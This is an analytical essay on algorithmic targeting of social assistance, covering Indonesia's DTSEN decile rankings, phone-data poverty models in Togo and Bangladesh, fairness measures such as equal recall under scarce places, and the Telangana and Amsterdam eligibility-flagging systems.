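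A family's decile can decide whether it gets social assistance or subsidised fuel. In *'Desil-desilan'*, Nugroho (2026) objects that officials treat a statistical estimate as beyond dispute. The complaints in August and September 2026 were about both poor people ranked too high and wealthy people ranked too low. The Jakarta Post editorial *Faulty tool costs fortune* (2026) describes pedicab drivers whom the registry labelled wealthy and a millionaire lawmaker who qualified for aid. Such cases prove that serious errors occur, but not how common they are.

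BPS has acknowledged a 23% error rate in its model for estimating household spending, according to *Social aid exclusion errors spur call for bigger data registry budget* (Khalisha, 2026). The figure describes the spending model, not the selection of recipients, so it doesn't mean that Indonesia misses 23% of its poor families.

If 23% is the typical error in a spending estimate, its effect depends on how close a family is to the cut-off. Suppose families who spend less than 1,000 qualify for a subsidy, and the model overestimates the spending of two of them by 23%. A family that spends 600 gets an estimate of 738 and still qualifies, while one that spends 900 gets an estimate of 1,107 and does not. If the model overestimated every family's spending by 23%, no family would change decile.

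Even if 23% were the share of families that the model puts on the wrong side of a cut-off, that figure would not determine the miss rate. Among 100 families, 40 of them needy, 23 errors could consist of 3 missed families and 20 wrongly included ones, a miss rate of 7.5%, or of 20 missed families and 3 wrongly included ones, a miss rate of 50%. To establish the miss rate, BPS could measure spending in a random sample of families and publish the share of needy ones that the ranking excludes.

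*BPS Luruskan soal Desil DTSEN* (Pangastuti, 2026) reports that the office responded to the complaints by saying that families can update their records, but that an update does not automatically change their decile. A decile is a rank, so it also depends on other families' scores. Updating cannot help a family whose record is accurate but whose wealth the formula overestimates. For example, a pedicab driver who inherited a solid house could correct a record that wrongly lists a car, which may lower the driver's score, but could not change how the formula counts the house.

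Some proposed remedies have the same limitation. Republika's *DPR Ungkap Masalah Inclusion dan Exclusion Error Data Subsidi, Minta BPS Perbaiki* (2026) reports that members of parliament asked BPS to fix both inclusion and exclusion errors, and mentions biometric identification as an option. Biometrics could confirm people's identities and remove duplicate records, but would not improve estimates of what they spend. Analysts cited in *Data update snags cloud DTSEN's sole use in subsidy targeting* (Ghifari, 2026) suggested adding other sources of data on people's finances, which could help with families whose visible traits are misleading. *Getting social assistance targeting right* (Maharda, 2026) argues that the complaints are a reason to refine the system, not abandon it. That seems right if the alternative is no data at all, but it makes a published miss rate more urgent, because without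 one nobody can tell whether a refinement has worked.

Scores can also change how people behave. In *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?*, Pritadrajati (2026) describes earlier research on Indonesian cash transfers from 2005, 2008 and 2013. In the first year after the later programmes, formal employment fell by around 8%, mainly because recipients were less likely to move into formal jobs. These programmes used employment status and occupation to rank households, so people may have feared losing future aid if they took a formal job. The effects were short-lived, and Pritadrajati notes that little is known about how people respond to more complicated algorithms.

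### Phone records in Togo

When the pandemic began in 2020, Togo had no registry of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, contained no information on wealth. The government started a programme called Novissi that paid people through their phones. At first it paid informal workers in and around the capital. Applied to the whole country, that rule would have included 24% of the poorest 29%, fewer than a random draw would have.

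To extend the programme to poor rural areas, the government worked with the charity GiveDirectly and with Aiken and colleagues. They used a satellite map to choose the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. The researchers then surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers and trained a model to predict poverty from their phone records, including calls, texts, mobile payments, data use and the locations of the cell towers they used. The model scored every active subscriber, and the programme had enough money for the poorest 29% of those who registered in the chosen cantons.

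In the simulation, payments targeted with the phone model reached 47% of the poor subscribers. Paying everyone in the poorest cantons until the money ran out reached 33%, and doing the same with prefectures, which are larger, reached 39%. A random draw would have reached about 30%, so much of the phone model's 14-point lead over the canton method comes from how badly that method did. The model led the prefecture method by 8 points, but this comparison may be slightly biased against the model because the researchers judged who was truly poor with a proxy means test that included a person's prefecture.

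They used that test because they could not measure consumption over the phone. So the 47% is the share of people classed as poor by the formula whom the phone model also classed as poor. In a separate check with national data, every method looked more accurate when judged against the formula than against real consumption, so the true figure for rural Togo may be below 47%. But the choice of benchmark hardly changed how the phone model compared with the other methods.

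Phone models also lose accuracy quickly as their data ages. When the training survey, or both the survey and the phone records, was about 18 months old, the share of poor people the model identified fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the model's advantage over targeting by prefecture.

### The comparison in Bangladesh

In 2023 GiveDirectly gave about $300 each to 22,000 households in Cox's Bazar, a district in southern Bangladesh. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to find the poorest 21% of households there. Unlike the rural study in Togo, it measured consumption directly, through interviews with 5,006 households.

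The phone model used 1,578 statistics about each subscriber's phone use, and the proxy means test used 45 household traits. In the third method, groups of 12 to 25 residents met and ranked the households in their neighbourhood. The table compares the results with those from Togo. The miss rates and false positive rates are derived from the published shares.

| Programme and method | Share of the poor found | Miss rate (FNR) | False positive rate |
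|---|---|---|---|
| **Rural Togo, poorest 29% of subscribers** | | | |
| Phone model | 47% | 53% | 22% |
| Poorest cantons | 33% | 67% | 27% |
| **All of Togo (simulation), poorest 29%** | | | |
| Proxy means test | 63% | 37% | 15% |
| Phone model | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Poorest cantons | 48% | 52% | 21% |
| **Cox's Bazar, poorest 21%** | | | |
| Proxy means test | 52% | 48% | 13% |
| Phone model | 32% | 68% | 18% |
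| Community meetings | 26% | 74% | 20% |

In the headline results, the phone model did better than the alternative in rural Togo (47% against 33%) and worse in Bangladesh (32% against 52%), but the alternative was a map in Togo and a detailed household survey in Bangladesh. When researchers could compare the phone model with a proxy means test, the proxy means test did better in both countries.

The gap was still wider in Bangladesh, at 20 points compared with 13. One reason is that the households in Cox's Bazar live in a small region and are more alike than households across a whole country. The Togo sample also left out households without usable phone records.

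Phone targeting matched one survey-based method, in which interviewers asked people privately how well off their neighbours were. That method identified 31% of the poorest households, while the standard survey method, the proxy means test, identified 52%. GiveDirectly presents the result more favourably, stating that phone targeting "matched survey-based methods".

The community meetings had the highest miss rate, but the organisers had asked residents to identify the households with the lowest "socioeconomic status" rather than the lowest consumption. Residents were about 12 percentage points more likely to select widows and widowers than other people who were similar in consumption and other characteristics. Aiken and colleagues suggest that neighbours may know about hardships that a survey overlooks, or may care about more than consumption.

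If a community thinks that a widow with average consumption should get aid, selecting her still counts as an error in the table. The 74% miss rate therefore includes both mistakes about who is poor and disagreement about who should get help. A planner could separate the two by asking residents which traits should count before they rank anyone, then measuring errors against their answer. Economists are still working on this problem, and *Target What?* (Hanna, Breza and colleagues, 2026) is about the foundations of poverty targeting.

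### People whom the model never scores

A model's error rate covers only the people in its test data, and these are usually people it can score. In Togo, Aiken and colleagues identified five other hurdles that could keep a poor person out of the rural programme:

| Requirement | Estimated share who met it |
|---|---|
| Being registered to vote | 83–98% |
| Having access to a phone and SIM card | 50–85% |
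| Having used the SIM card recently enough to get a score | 72–97% |
| Trying to register | 35–46% |
| Completing the registration | 72% of those who tried |

We cannot simply multiply these shares because the hurdles overlap; someone without a phone, for example, also did not try to register. About 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded. The model identified 61% of the poor people who had a voter card and completed registration. If poor voters registered as often as others, roughly 18% of them would have received money (0.40 × 0.72 × 0.61). About 27% of registrations came from SIM cards without a usable history. If none of these people were paid, the figure falls to about 13%.

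The model's miss rate was 53%, whereas the programme's was probably above 80%. Part of the difference is due to the budget, which covered about 60,000 people. The poorest 29% of voters in those cantons numbered about 153,000, so even perfect selection would have missed 61% of them.

A better model would not help people who have no score. Pritadrajati writes that average accuracy can rise "while the same households keep being missed". Someone who sells food from home or works on a farm at harvest time may leave almost no record that an algorithm could use.

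Leaving households out of the phone data matters more when they are poorer than the rest. In Togo's national survey, households that gave no phone number consumed $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one, so the sample for the phone model left out many of the poorest. In Cox's Bazar, only 4% of households had no phone, and they were no poorer than the rest.

The researchers in Bangladesh also counted households without a phone score correctly, ranking them last so that the poor ones count as missed. Only 6% of households lacked a score. If poor households were as likely as others to lack one, the phone model found about 34% of the poor households it could rank, compared with 32% of all poor households. In Togo the same rule would have mattered far more, because 32% of the households in the national survey had no matching phone records.

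### Fairness checks in Togo

Aiken and colleagues checked whether the phone model in Togo treated groups differently by gender, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, number of children and marital status. They found that it did not wrongly exclude women systematically more often than men, or create significant exclusion errors for particular ethnic groups. Accuracy differed slightly between groups. No method treated all groups equally, and the geographic methods had the largest disparities.

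These results are reassuring about the model, but they are not a test of equalised odds. One of the checks compares the share of a group that the programme selects with the share that is poor. The researchers call this demographic parity, although that term usually means selecting the same share of every group. If TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives in a group of *N* households, the difference is

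(TP + FP) / *N* − (TP + FN) / *N* = (FP − FN) / *N*

The true positives cancel. The result is zero whenever a group has as many wrongful inclusions as misses, however many of each there are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Poor households | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Poor households missed | 3 | 15 |
| Other households selected | 3 | 15 |
| Share selected minus share poor | 0 | 0 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 50% |

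The other check compares each household's predicted rank with its true rank, which can show that a model consistently ranks one group as richer than it is. But the check includes households far from the cut-off, so it does not give a miss rate either. Publishing the FNR and FPR for each group would show directly how often the model wrongly excludes or includes households in that group.

The checks also cover only heads of household with phone records, so they leave out a much larger gap between men and women, which is in who has a phone. In rural Togo, 71% of men and 33% of women owned a phone in 2018 and 2019. If the model found 47% of the poor phone owners of each sex, and nobody else could take part, the programme would reach 33% of poor men and 16% of poor women. The miss rates among all poor people would then be 67% for men and 84% for women, even though the model's own miss rate was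 53% for both. The real gap was probably smaller, because phone ownership had grown by the time of the programme and people could register their own SIM card on a shared phone.

### Which error does more harm

The usual argument that missing a poor household is worse than paying a richer one rests on diminishing returns: the same sum matters more to someone who has less. Economists represent this with a utility function, which converts consumption into a measure of well-being. A common choice is the logarithm. For a transfer of 100, it gives

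- ln(400) − ln(300) = 0.288 for a household that consumes 300
- ln(1,300) − ln(1,200) = 0.080 for a household that consumes 1,200

The poorer household benefits 3.6 times as much from the money. If a programme with one place left pays the richer household by mistake, the net loss is 0.208. This is less than the 0.288 the poorer household would have gained, because the richer household still gains something.

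The ratio depends heavily on the choice of function. The Togo and Bangladesh studies both use one in which well-being depends on −1/*c*², where *c* is consumption, so the value of extra money falls faster as consumption rises. With that function, the transfer does about 47 times as much good for the poorer household. The data cannot determine which function is right, because the choice expresses how much priority a society gives to its poorest members.

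Aiken and colleagues estimate that screening 100,000 households in Bangladesh would cost $177,900 with a proxy means test and $46,600 with phone data. With a budget of $5 million, the savings from using phone data would raise each recipient's payment by only $7, from $229 to $236. This would not make up for missing many more of the poor, because phone data would achieve only 45.1% of the gain in well-being from perfect, free targeting, compared with 58.5% for the proxy means test and 32.6% for a random draw.

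In Togo the result was the reverse, with 68.1% for phone data and 65.7% for the proxy means test. The same $5 million had to cover the screening of 207,000 households, and phone data were closer to the proxy means test in accuracy. The calculation may understate the advantage of phone data. The reported cost of screening a household in Togo is $4.00, but the reported total of $311,650 matches the Bangladeshi cost of $1.25. At $4.00 the total would be about $881,000.

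A less accurate method can therefore do more good if a programme has little money for each household it must screen. With the accuracy and costs found in Cox's Bazar, phone data do more good when the budget is below $4 per household screened. GiveDirectly had about $50 per household. Government cash programmes in Bangladesh typically have $10 million to $300 million, and the country has 41 million households, so their budgets range from 24 cents to about $7 per household.

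The World Bank's point that errors near the cut-off matter little holds under either function. With the logarithmic function and a cut-off of 400, a transfer of 100 is worth 0.228 to a household that consumes 390 and 0.218 to one that consumes 410. Many wrongly included households are also poor by ordinary standards. In rural Togo, the programme's cut-off was equivalent to $1.18 a day, but 76% of the people surveyed were below the international poverty line of $1.90, so over-identification mostly meant helping poor people instead of even poorer ones.

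The utility calculation leaves out several practical matters, including that missed households are harder to find afterwards than wrongly included ones. At the miss rate of the proxy means test in Cox's Bazar, a programme that selects 21,000 of 100,000 households misses about 10,000 poor ones and wrongly includes about 10,000 others. An inspector who visits recipients at random would find an error in almost half of the homes. Only about one in eight households without aid is a missed poor one, so finding the same number of errors among them would take nearly four times as many visits. A missed area may be even harder to notice if the programme has no staff there.

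If officials rely on missed households to come forward, those households have to put in time and effort. Registering for Novissi took four attempts on average, and 28% of those who tried never succeeded. Appealing against a score is likely to be harder, because the family has to show that it is poorer than its house or phone records suggest. A full consumption interview could settle such a case, but in Bangladesh it cost about $10 per household, eight times as much as the short survey for a proxy means test. A programme that corrects only reported errors will tend to help people who understand the rules and have time to complain.

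Over-identification also uses up money that could have paid for more places or larger transfers. Once people depend on a benefit, taking it away can do more harm than never having paid it. Over-identification may also weaken public support. A lawmaker on the aid list makes a simple news story, while a family missing from the list may go unnoticed. If voters conclude that the money goes to the rich, they may support a smaller budget, and poor households would then lose aid because others received it by mistake.

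## Programmes with too few places: equalising errors under a fixed budget

Many assistance programmes have far fewer places than people in need, so officials rank everyone by a score and work down the list until the places run out. Researchers usually judge the fairness of these programmes by equal recall, which means that people in need have the same chance of getting a place whichever group they belong to. In the programmes where researchers have tried it, equal recall had very little downside. But it does not add places, and some researchers argue that the shortage itself drives the inequality.

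The studies below code the people in need, or at risk, as the positive class, so a missed person is a false negative.

### Why recall, and why it is so low

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, argue that the right measure depends on what happens to people who receive a positive label. False positives matter most when the label leads to detention, but when it leads to help, the main worry is failing to reach someone who needs it.

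Equal recall is the same condition as equal miss rates, but recall is easier to compare when places are scarce. Suppose a programme reaches 4% of needy people in one group and 2% in another. Needy people in the first group are twice as likely to get help, yet the miss rates look almost identical, at 96% and 98%.

Such high miss rates are normal. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to support students at risk of dropping out, and Rodolfa and colleagues built a model to choose 10,000 of about 300,000 students in the state of San Salvador. About a quarter of the students, roughly 75,000, do not return the next year. Even a perfect model could reach only 13% of them. The actual model was about twice as precise as a random draw, which implies that around 5,000 of the 10,000 were future dropouts. Its recall was about 7% and its miss rate 93%.

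When the number of places is fixed, overall recall and precision rise and fall together, because every place that goes to a needy person improves both. Officials cannot raise recall by lowering the cut-off and accepting more false positives. They can raise it only by improving the ranking or moving places between groups.

### Equalised odds with 200 places

Suppose a programme has 200 places for two groups of 1,000 people. In group A 100 people are in need, and in group B 300 are. The programme satisfies equalised odds as follows:

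| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| In need | 100 | 300 |
| of whom selected | 30 | 90 |
| Not in need | 900 | 700 |
| of whom selected | 45 | 35 |
| Places used | 75 | 125 |
| Recall | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 40% | 72% |

The budget ties the two error rates together. There are 400 people in need and 1,600 who are not, so filling every place means that

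400 × recall + 1,600 × FPR = 200

A recall of 30% therefore requires an FPR of 5%. With perfect knowledge of who is in need, recall would be 50% and the FPR zero. A lottery would give 10% for both.

Precision differs between the groups because their base rates differ, as in the dispute over criminal risk scores. People in group B could object that their group has three quarters of the people in need but gets only five eighths of the places. Someone in group B who just misses out is also probably more likely to be in need than the last person selected in group A, given the large gap in precision, although the precision figures do not prove this because they are averages over everyone selected. The 70 needy people in group A who were missed could object that 45 of their group's 75 places went to people who did not need them. Whoever pays for the programme could object to the 80 places that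 went to people not in need.

It is harder to say who benefits from equal false positive rates, since they only give people who are not in need the same chance of an undeserved benefit. I cannot see why a programme should give up even one correct selection for that, which is a good reason to ask for equal recall instead of equalised odds.

### Cut-offs for each group

The simplest way to equalise recall is to set a separate cut-off for each group. Rodolfa and colleagues do this in three steps:

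1. They take a past group of people whose outcomes are known, and rank the members of each group by score.
2. For each person, they calculate what share of the group's needy members the programme would find if it stopped there.
3. They merge the groups, sort everyone by that share, and take people from the top until the places run out.

The last step fixes how many places each group gets. Officials then give those places to the highest scorers in each group of the next intake, whose outcomes are still unknown. Recall always rises as a cut-off falls, so apart from ties, only one split of a given number of places equalises recall across the groups.

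Quotas that divide places in proportion to need, for example between urban and rural areas, equalise recall only if the ranking is equally precise within each group.

Now suppose that the score in the example predicts need somewhat better in group A. The table compares three ways of using the same score:

| Rule | Group A: places, needy found | Group B: places, needy found | Recall, A and B | Total needy found |
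|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 47, 29 | 153, 104 | 29%, 35% | 133 |
| Separate cut-offs, equal recall | 57, 33 | 143, 99 | 33%, 33% | 132 |
| Equalised odds | 75, 30 | 125, 90 | 30%, 30% | 120 |

Equalising recall here means only one fewer correct selection, because the ten people who lose a place in group B are only slightly more likely to be in need than the ten who gain one in group A. The loss would be larger if the score predicted need much less accurately in one group, since the programme would then have to select people far down that group's list.

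### The randomised adjustment

Equalised odds is harder to achieve because each cut-off sets both recall and FPR. A cut-off that gives group A the same recall as group B will usually give it a different FPR.

Hardt and colleagues solve this by adding chance. Officials can toss a weighted coin for each person to decide which of two rules applies, and the group's error rates then fall between those of the two rules. In the example, the 75 highest scorers in group A include 40 people in need, which gives a recall of 40% and an FPR of 3.9%. To match group B's recall of 30% and FPR of 5%, officials apply the score with a probability of 69% and otherwise enter the person in a lottery with a 7.5% chance of a place. On average, about 52 of the 75 places then go to high scorers and 23 go by lottery.

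So the adjustment works by making selection in group A less accurate. Ten fewer needy people in that group get a place, and nobody in group B gains. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also identifies cases where constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

One way to prevent this is to rule out wasteful allocations before comparing the rest. *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) starts from the principle "first do no harm" and considers only allocations in which no group could do better without another doing worse. It then selects the fairest of these. This approach would reject an allocation that finds 30 needy people in group A and 90 in group B if another finds 33 and 99, no matter how equal the first one's error rates are.

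### Legal limits on using group membership

Both adjustments require officials to know each person's group and to treat people with the same score differently because of it, which the law often restricts. In the United States, a government that classifies people by race must show that it has a compelling reason and that its rule is narrowly tailored to it. Rules based on sex also need a strong justification, and the Supreme Court struck down the Oklahoma beer law because the state's arrest statistics did not provide one. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 generally forbids treating someone less favourably because of their race or sex, although it allows proportionate positive action to overcome a disadvantage.

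A separate cut-off for Black applicants could therefore face a legal challenge even if it was meant to correct a model that missed more of them. Cut-offs based on neighbourhood income or rural location are usually safer, since neither is a protected trait in these laws, but a court may look harder at them if officials chose them as a substitute for race. Rodolfa and colleagues leave the legal implications of their method to future work.

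### Four tests of equal recall

Rodolfa and colleagues tested group cut-offs in four settings. Three came from projects with public agencies. For the fourth, they simulated a programme using public data from DonorsChoose, an American charity through which teachers raise money for their classrooms.

| Setting | Positive class | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | jailed again within a year | 500 | white and non-white residents |
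| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | serious violation within a year | 500 | richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Support for students, El Salvador | does not return to school | 10,000 | students too old for their grade, and others |
| Help for classroom projects, DonorsChoose | not fully funded in four months | 1,000 | schools with high poverty, and others |

Without adjustment, all four settings had substantial gaps in recall. The smallest was in Johnson County, where recall was about 50% higher for white than for non-white residents. In El Salvador the gap reached 250%. The San Jose model was better at finding violations in richer neighbourhoods, so tenants in poorer ones were more likely to stay in unsafe housing.

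The group cut-offs reduced the gaps substantially. In Johnson County, recall had been 40% to 100% higher for white residents than for Black residents, depending on the year, and the adjustment made it nearly equal. The researchers set the cut-offs on earlier data and tested them on later data, so the result does not depend on knowing the outcomes in advance.

Precision did not change by more than one percentage point in any of the settings. Rodolfa and colleagues also report that the changes were not statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence than the small size of the changes, because each setting had only five to ten test periods. One percentage point would be 5 of the 500 people in Johnson County, or 100 of the 10,000 students in El Salvador.

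More complicated methods did no better. Choosing the best model separately for each group was unreliable for Hispanic residents of Johnson County, who made up about 11% of the data. With so few people, a model can look more precise than it is, and the programme then reserves too few places for the group. When the researchers resampled the data to raise the Hispanic share above 20%, this method did as well as the simpler ones.

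They also tested a method that builds equal miss rates into the model's training. It failed to equalise miss rates among the 500 people selected, and did no better than an ordinary model. A constraint on the model as a whole may not hold at the top of the list, where a programme with few places makes all its selections.

Four settings are too few to establish that equalising recall always causes little loss of accuracy. Each test also adjusted for only one trait. El Salvador's ministry was concerned about age, gender and rural students, and Rodolfa and colleagues acknowledge that improving fairness on one trait could worsen it on another.

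*Algorithmic Targeting of Social Policies* (Noriega-Campero et al., 2020), a study of poverty targeting in two developing countries, found a similar need for explicit adjustments. Machine learning could have extended aid to nearly a million more poor people without extra spending. But the existing rules and the new models both produced unequal errors between groups unless the researchers imposed parity. In interviews, local institutions disagreed on which fairness standard to use, so the researchers proposed a platform on which each institution could set its own. Equalising recall is easy once officials have chosen the groups, but the interviews suggest that this choice can be contentious.

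### Rental assistance in Allegheny County

Officials may also want recall to be unequal. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes work with Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which can help about 100 tenants a month. The county handles applications in the order they arrive. Of the tenants facing eviction each month, about 75 become homeless within a year, and about 50 of those never apply for help.

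The researchers trained models on county records to predict who would use homelessness services in the next 12 months. On average, 20 of the 100 highest-scoring tenants did so, compared with 15 if the county ranked people by how recently they had been homeless, and 3 if it used a stand-in for the current waiting list.

Average recall was 22%. Unlike in El Salvador, a lack of places does not explain the misses, because 100 places would be enough for all 75 people if the county knew who they were.

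The researchers report a ratio of Black to white recall of 1.34 for their random forest and 1.14 for their logistic regression, their two best models. They name equal opportunity as their fairness principle. Strict equal opportunity requires a ratio of one, but they wanted a higher ratio because about 60% of the people who became homeless were Black, compared with 14% of the county's population.

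The population figures alone are a weak argument for a recall ratio above one. If Black tenants are at higher risk, equal recall already gives them more places, in proportion to the number who would become homeless. A higher ratio needs a further reason, for example that homelessness does more harm to people who face discrimination when looking for a new home.

The higher ratio has little practical effect. Suppose 45 of the 75 people are Black and 30 are white, and the model finds 22% of them overall. With equal recall, it would find about 10 Black and 7 white tenants. With a ratio of 1.34, it would find about 11 and 5.5, a difference of about one person in each cohort.

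A much larger gap has nothing to do with race. The random forest found 55% of those who had been homeless before, but only 4% of those who became homeless for the first time, who are about half of the total. The current process does the opposite. In one cohort, more than 80% of the people who received rental assistance had never been homeless. Replacing the waiting list with the model could therefore take help away from first-timers, and an audit by race and gender would not detect this. (The models also found slightly fewer women than men, with recall ratios of 0.9 and 0.87.)

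Vajiac and colleagues took the 100 highest scores, without separate cut-offs by race, and looked for models that met their fairness goals. That can work if some accurate models happen to be fair enough, but in Johnson County every unadjusted model had a significant gap.

### Errors that nobody can observe

Helping people also makes it harder to measure recall. If a tenant gets rental assistance and keeps their home, auditors cannot tell from the records whether the money prevented homelessness or the tenant would have kept the home anyway. Kallus and Zhou (2019) show in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions* that auditors therefore cannot fully determine the recall of such programmes, even with experimental data.

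In the Allegheny study, for example, researchers ran the model alongside the existing process from September 2022 without acting on its list. Of the 100 people on the list, 22 used homelessness services within a year. But 12 of the 100 had received rental assistance through the normal process, and 8 of those 12 did not use the services. Some or all of the 8 might have used them without the assistance, so between 22 and 30 of the 100 predictions may have been right.

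This uncertainty can also distort comparisons between groups. If assistance had mostly reached white tenants and had worked, more white tenants who really were at risk would count as false positives, and an auditor would misjudge recall for that group.

Some of the false positives were in need by a broader definition. Of the 100 people the model would have selected in May 2019, 25 became homeless within one year and 32 within four.

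### Does scarcity cause the inequality?

Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, argue that the shortage of places is itself a source of inequality. In their model, a programme sorts people into ranked categories and serves the highest category first. If places run out within a category, everyone in it has an equal chance of getting one. They conclude that, as places become scarcer, the relative gap between two groups can become arbitrarily large.

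Suppose a town has 1,000 northern and 1,000 southern residents. The top category contains 200 northerners and 20 southerners, and everyone else is in a lower category.

| Places | Northerners served | Southerners served | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 398 | 28% | 11.8% | 2.4 |
| 110 | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| 22 | 2% | 0.2% | 10 |

The ratio rises as the number of places falls, but it stops at 10 once only the top category gets help. Moon and Guha's appendix gives a formula for this limit, which depends on how many members of each group are in the top category. In a town with fixed categories and at least one southerner in the top one, the ratio therefore has a maximum. It can be arbitrarily large only in the sense that the top category could contain very few southerners, or none.

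The gap in Moon and Guha's real example is modest. Their data cover people in shelters in a large North American city, where families often have priority over single adults and refugees are more likely to be in families. If 5% of people got housing under strict priority, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of others would be housed, which Moon and Guha describe as a 26% advantage for refugees. Reserving 70% of the places for families and 30% for single adults would halve the advantage to 13%.

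A relative gap can grow without limit if the programme ranks individuals by a continuous score. This is the case that Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, analyse. They assume that scores in each group follow a bell curve, and derive that the ratio between the groups' chances of selection grows roughly in proportion to

exp(*t* × ρ × Δ)

Here *t* is the cut-off, which rises as places become scarcer; ρ is how accurately the score reflects a person's true risk; and Δ is the difference in average risk between the groups. Scarcity and accuracy multiply each other's effect.

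For example, suppose the groups' average risks are half a standard deviation apart and the score is perfectly accurate. People in the higher-risk group are 1.9 times as likely to be selected if the cut-off is one standard deviation above the lower-risk group's average, and 4.6 times as likely if it is three standard deviations above. If ρ is 0.5, these ratios fall to 1.4 and 2.2.

Moon and colleagues found the same pattern in two real datasets. When only 5% of people could be selected, a model of US breast cancer deaths would select 8.8% of Black patients and 4.5% of white patients. A model of child welfare cases in Toronto would select 9.1% of families in the inner city and 3.2% of families further out. Adding random noise to the scores narrowed the gaps.

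But these ratios compare how often each group is selected and don't measure how many people in need are missed. The breast cancer model selects more Black patients because it predicts that they are more likely to die. If the prediction is right, that gap reflects need, and Hardt and colleagues' objection to demographic parity applies too. A lottery would give both groups the same chance of selection, but with places for 5% of patients it would miss 95% of those in need in each group. Moon and colleagues accept that their result does not determine whether a gap is good or bad.

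Scarcity can still make recall unequal if need is more severe in one group. Groups A and B again have 100 and 300 people in need. Suppose that 10 of those in A and 90 of those in B are in severe need, and that officials know exactly who is in need. They serve severe cases first and allocate any remaining places by lottery among the other people in need.

| Places | Recall, group A | Recall, group B |
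|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 40% | 53% |
| 100 | 10% | 30% |

With 100 places, a needy person in group B is three times as likely to get help as one in group A, even though officials have made no mistakes. To equalise recall, they would have to move 15 places from people in severe need in group B to people in less severe need in group A. This seems wrong to me. Equal recall is a reasonable aim when the people counted as needy are about equally needy, but not when one group's cases are much worse.

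The evidence from Johnson County also suggests that these gaps can be corrected when places are scarce. Rodolfa and colleagues varied the number of places, and group cut-offs reduced the racial gaps in recall at every size they tried, with almost no loss of precision. They suspect that scarcity may even make this loss smaller. Near the top of a ranking, many people just above and just below the cut-off are in need, so swapping some of them has little effect on precision. They have not tested this explanation.

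Moon and colleagues propose two remedies, apart from adding places. Officials could hold a lottery weighted by score, or put people into broad bands and draw lots within a band. Drawing lots makes sense when the score cannot reliably show who in a band has greater need. If it can, the lottery gives some places to people with less need.

### More places or better predictions?

A programme that misses most people in need could spend extra money on better predictions or on more places. In El Salvador, better predictions could at most double the number of future dropouts reached, from about 5,000 to 10,000. That would still leave 65,000 without support. In Allegheny County, perfect predictions would allow the programme to reach all of the roughly 75 people in a cohort who become homeless within a year, without any new places.

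*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* builds on earlier theoretical work, which found that when a programme is very small, adding a few places usually does far more good than slightly improving prediction. But adding places may also cost much more. The paper compares the two options using a 2015 survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households. A cash transfer costs $100 per household, while the short survey for a proxy means test costs about $13. Many programmes have survey data for only a fraction of the population, so they could improve their targeting by surveying more households.

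The best split of money between surveys and transfers depended on how the researchers measured success. They looked at a typical programme with data on 20% of households and transfers for 5%. If the aim was to reach as many poor households as possible, the programme already had about the right balance, and extra money should go to both surveys and transfers. If the aim was to maximise a welfare function that gives much more weight to the poorest, much of the early money should go to surveys.

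The paper also covers German job seekers at risk of long-term unemployment. Records of their past contact with the employment agency provided most of the benefit of prediction, and other kinds of data added little. Under the costs the researchers assumed, an agency with those records should spend most of any further money on programme places.

A programme can also avoid the cost of predicting individual need by giving aid to everyone in the poorest areas. Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, found that this is more efficient than selecting individuals when budgets are small, data are expensive, inequality is high and individual need is hard to predict. High inequality between areas helps because a person's address then predicts their need better. But recall is zero in every area the programme does not choose.

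## Algorithms that look for ineligible claimants: Telangana and Amsterdam

Some welfare algorithms are used to find ineligible people rather than people in need. Samagra Vedika, in the Indian state of Telangana, links government records to find families who are too well off for subsidised food. Smart Check, which Amsterdam tested in 2023, flagged welfare applications that might contain errors. In both systems, a false positive is usually an eligible person wrongly flagged as suspect.

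In Telangana a family can lose its food ration because of a wrongful flag, so the false positive rate (FPR), the share of eligible families flagged, is also a miss rate, like the exclusion errors of poverty scores. In Amsterdam a flag led to an investigation, and the applicant could still get the benefit, though payments might arrive late. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes.

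### How Samagra Vedika links records

Telangana gives food security cards to families who earn less than 150,000 rupees ($1,823) a year in the countryside or 200,000 rupees in cities. A family does not qualify if it owns a car or a business, or if any member has a regular job. Officials used to check this through visits and paper documents. Since 2016 they have also had to consult Samagra Vedika, which combines up to 30 databases into profiles of the state's 30 million residents. They can overrule it, but must give reasons and evidence. These details come from *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (Pulitzer Center, 2024), an Al Jazeera investigation.

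The databases spell names and addresses in different ways, so the software has to guess which records belong to the same person. Amnesty International (2024) describes the usual steps of this technique, called entity resolution:

1. The software cleans the records, discards pairs that clearly do not match, and groups similar records together.
2. It compares the remaining pairs and scores how likely each pair is to be the same person.
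3. It joins the matching records into one profile.

Posidex, the company that built the system, keeps the exact design secret. A state presentation suggests that the system compares names, addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers and fathers' names.

Someone has to choose how high a score counts as a match. Suppose the software compares 10,000 claimants with the vehicle register, and 1,000 of them own a car:

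| Score needed for a match | Car owners found | Other claimants tagged as owners | False negative rate (FNR) | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 700 of 1,000 | 45 of 9,000 | 30% | 0.5% |
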